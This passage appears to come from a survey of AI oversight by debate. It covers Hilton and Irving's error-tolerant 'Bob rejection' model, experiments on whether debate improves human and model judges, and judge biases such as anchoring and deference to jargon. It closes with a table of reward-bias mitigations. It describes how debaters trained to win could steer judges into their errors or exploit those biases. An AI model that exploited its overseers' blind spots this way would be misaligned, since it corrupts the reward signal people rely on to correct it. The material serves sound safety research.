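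Hilton and Irving suggest assuming that humans are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but that we don't know which ones. In a debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Under a rule called "Bob rejection", Bob may pick a share ε of all possible questions and replace the human's answers with any he likes. When both debaters have unlimited reasoning ability, Alice can win only if her case survives every possible set of errors of that size.

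For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. He can defeat Alice's case if it rests on a single answer, but not if she has 11 separate arguments, each sufficient by itself and resting on a different question.

The share ε depends on the distribution of questions over which it is measured. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may steer towards strange questions that fall mostly within that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that debates reach would avoid this mismatch. Those questions are observable once the debaters are trained, but a low error rate on them is still an assumption.

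Bob also can't list every question he wants to reject. Hilton and Irving propose saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. A random sample of questions shows whether Cliff rejects more than the permitted share. This requires Cliff to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Hilton and Irving don't yet know how to avoid that.

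One commenter on the post objects that Bob might reject every answer relevant to the statement, since the relevant questions could be a tiny fraction of all questions. It is also hard to choose ε without knowing the right answers. One suggestion in the replies is to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger expert teams that have more time. Another option is to raise ε until the debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly, but this sets ε by what is practical, not what is safe.

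More recent experiments test simpler forms of debate, with mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge gives a stronger model better reward labels after a debate than after seeing the answer alone and, judging by its title, finds that it does. It also cites an earlier study of four kinds of oversight game. Debate did best in that study, but every method succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger.

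In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A trainer therefore can't assume that debate will improve a particular judge's labels.

Debate also requires that true arguments tend to persuade the judge more than false ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that judges favour information that fits what they already believe, and that ideally they would start neutral and not know which side the untrusted model supports. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment, planned for 400 people, on four further weaknesses: anchoring on an early claim, deferring to jargon, overlooking fallacies and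 preferring long arguments. Each participant judges one debate, and the researchers test whether exploiting a weakness shifts verdicts towards the debater who exploits it. If so, training debaters to win would reward them for exploiting that weakness.

Combining many assisted judgements raises the same difficulty as combining many judges. The forum version of *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that debate and similar methods have no good way to add up correlated evidence. Ten arguments for a conclusion may look like ten separate reasons to believe it, even when they all rest on one mistaken assumption.

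### Information needed and bias left over

| Method | Information needed | Bias left over |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a checker's rewards | The checker's error rates | Errors that depend on the content of the answer |
| Audit with trusted labels | True values for a sample, and which kinds of case to examine | Bias in rare or unexamined cases, and bias that appears after the audit |
| Weighting evaluators by trusted checks | A few known values, and some truthful evaluators | Bias on questions the checks don't cover, and bias all evaluators share |
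| Minimal penalty on agreement | A reliable detector of agreement, and which beliefs are false | Agreement already in the base policy, agreement the detector misses, and other biases |
| KL or χ² limit, early stopping | The correlation between signal and true value, or trusted measurements during training | The whole bias, with less effect on the policy |
| Several judges | Judges whose errors are largely independent | Errors the judges share |
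| Debate | Debaters who can expose mistakes, and a limit on how often the judge errs | Systematic errors on the questions that decide the debate |
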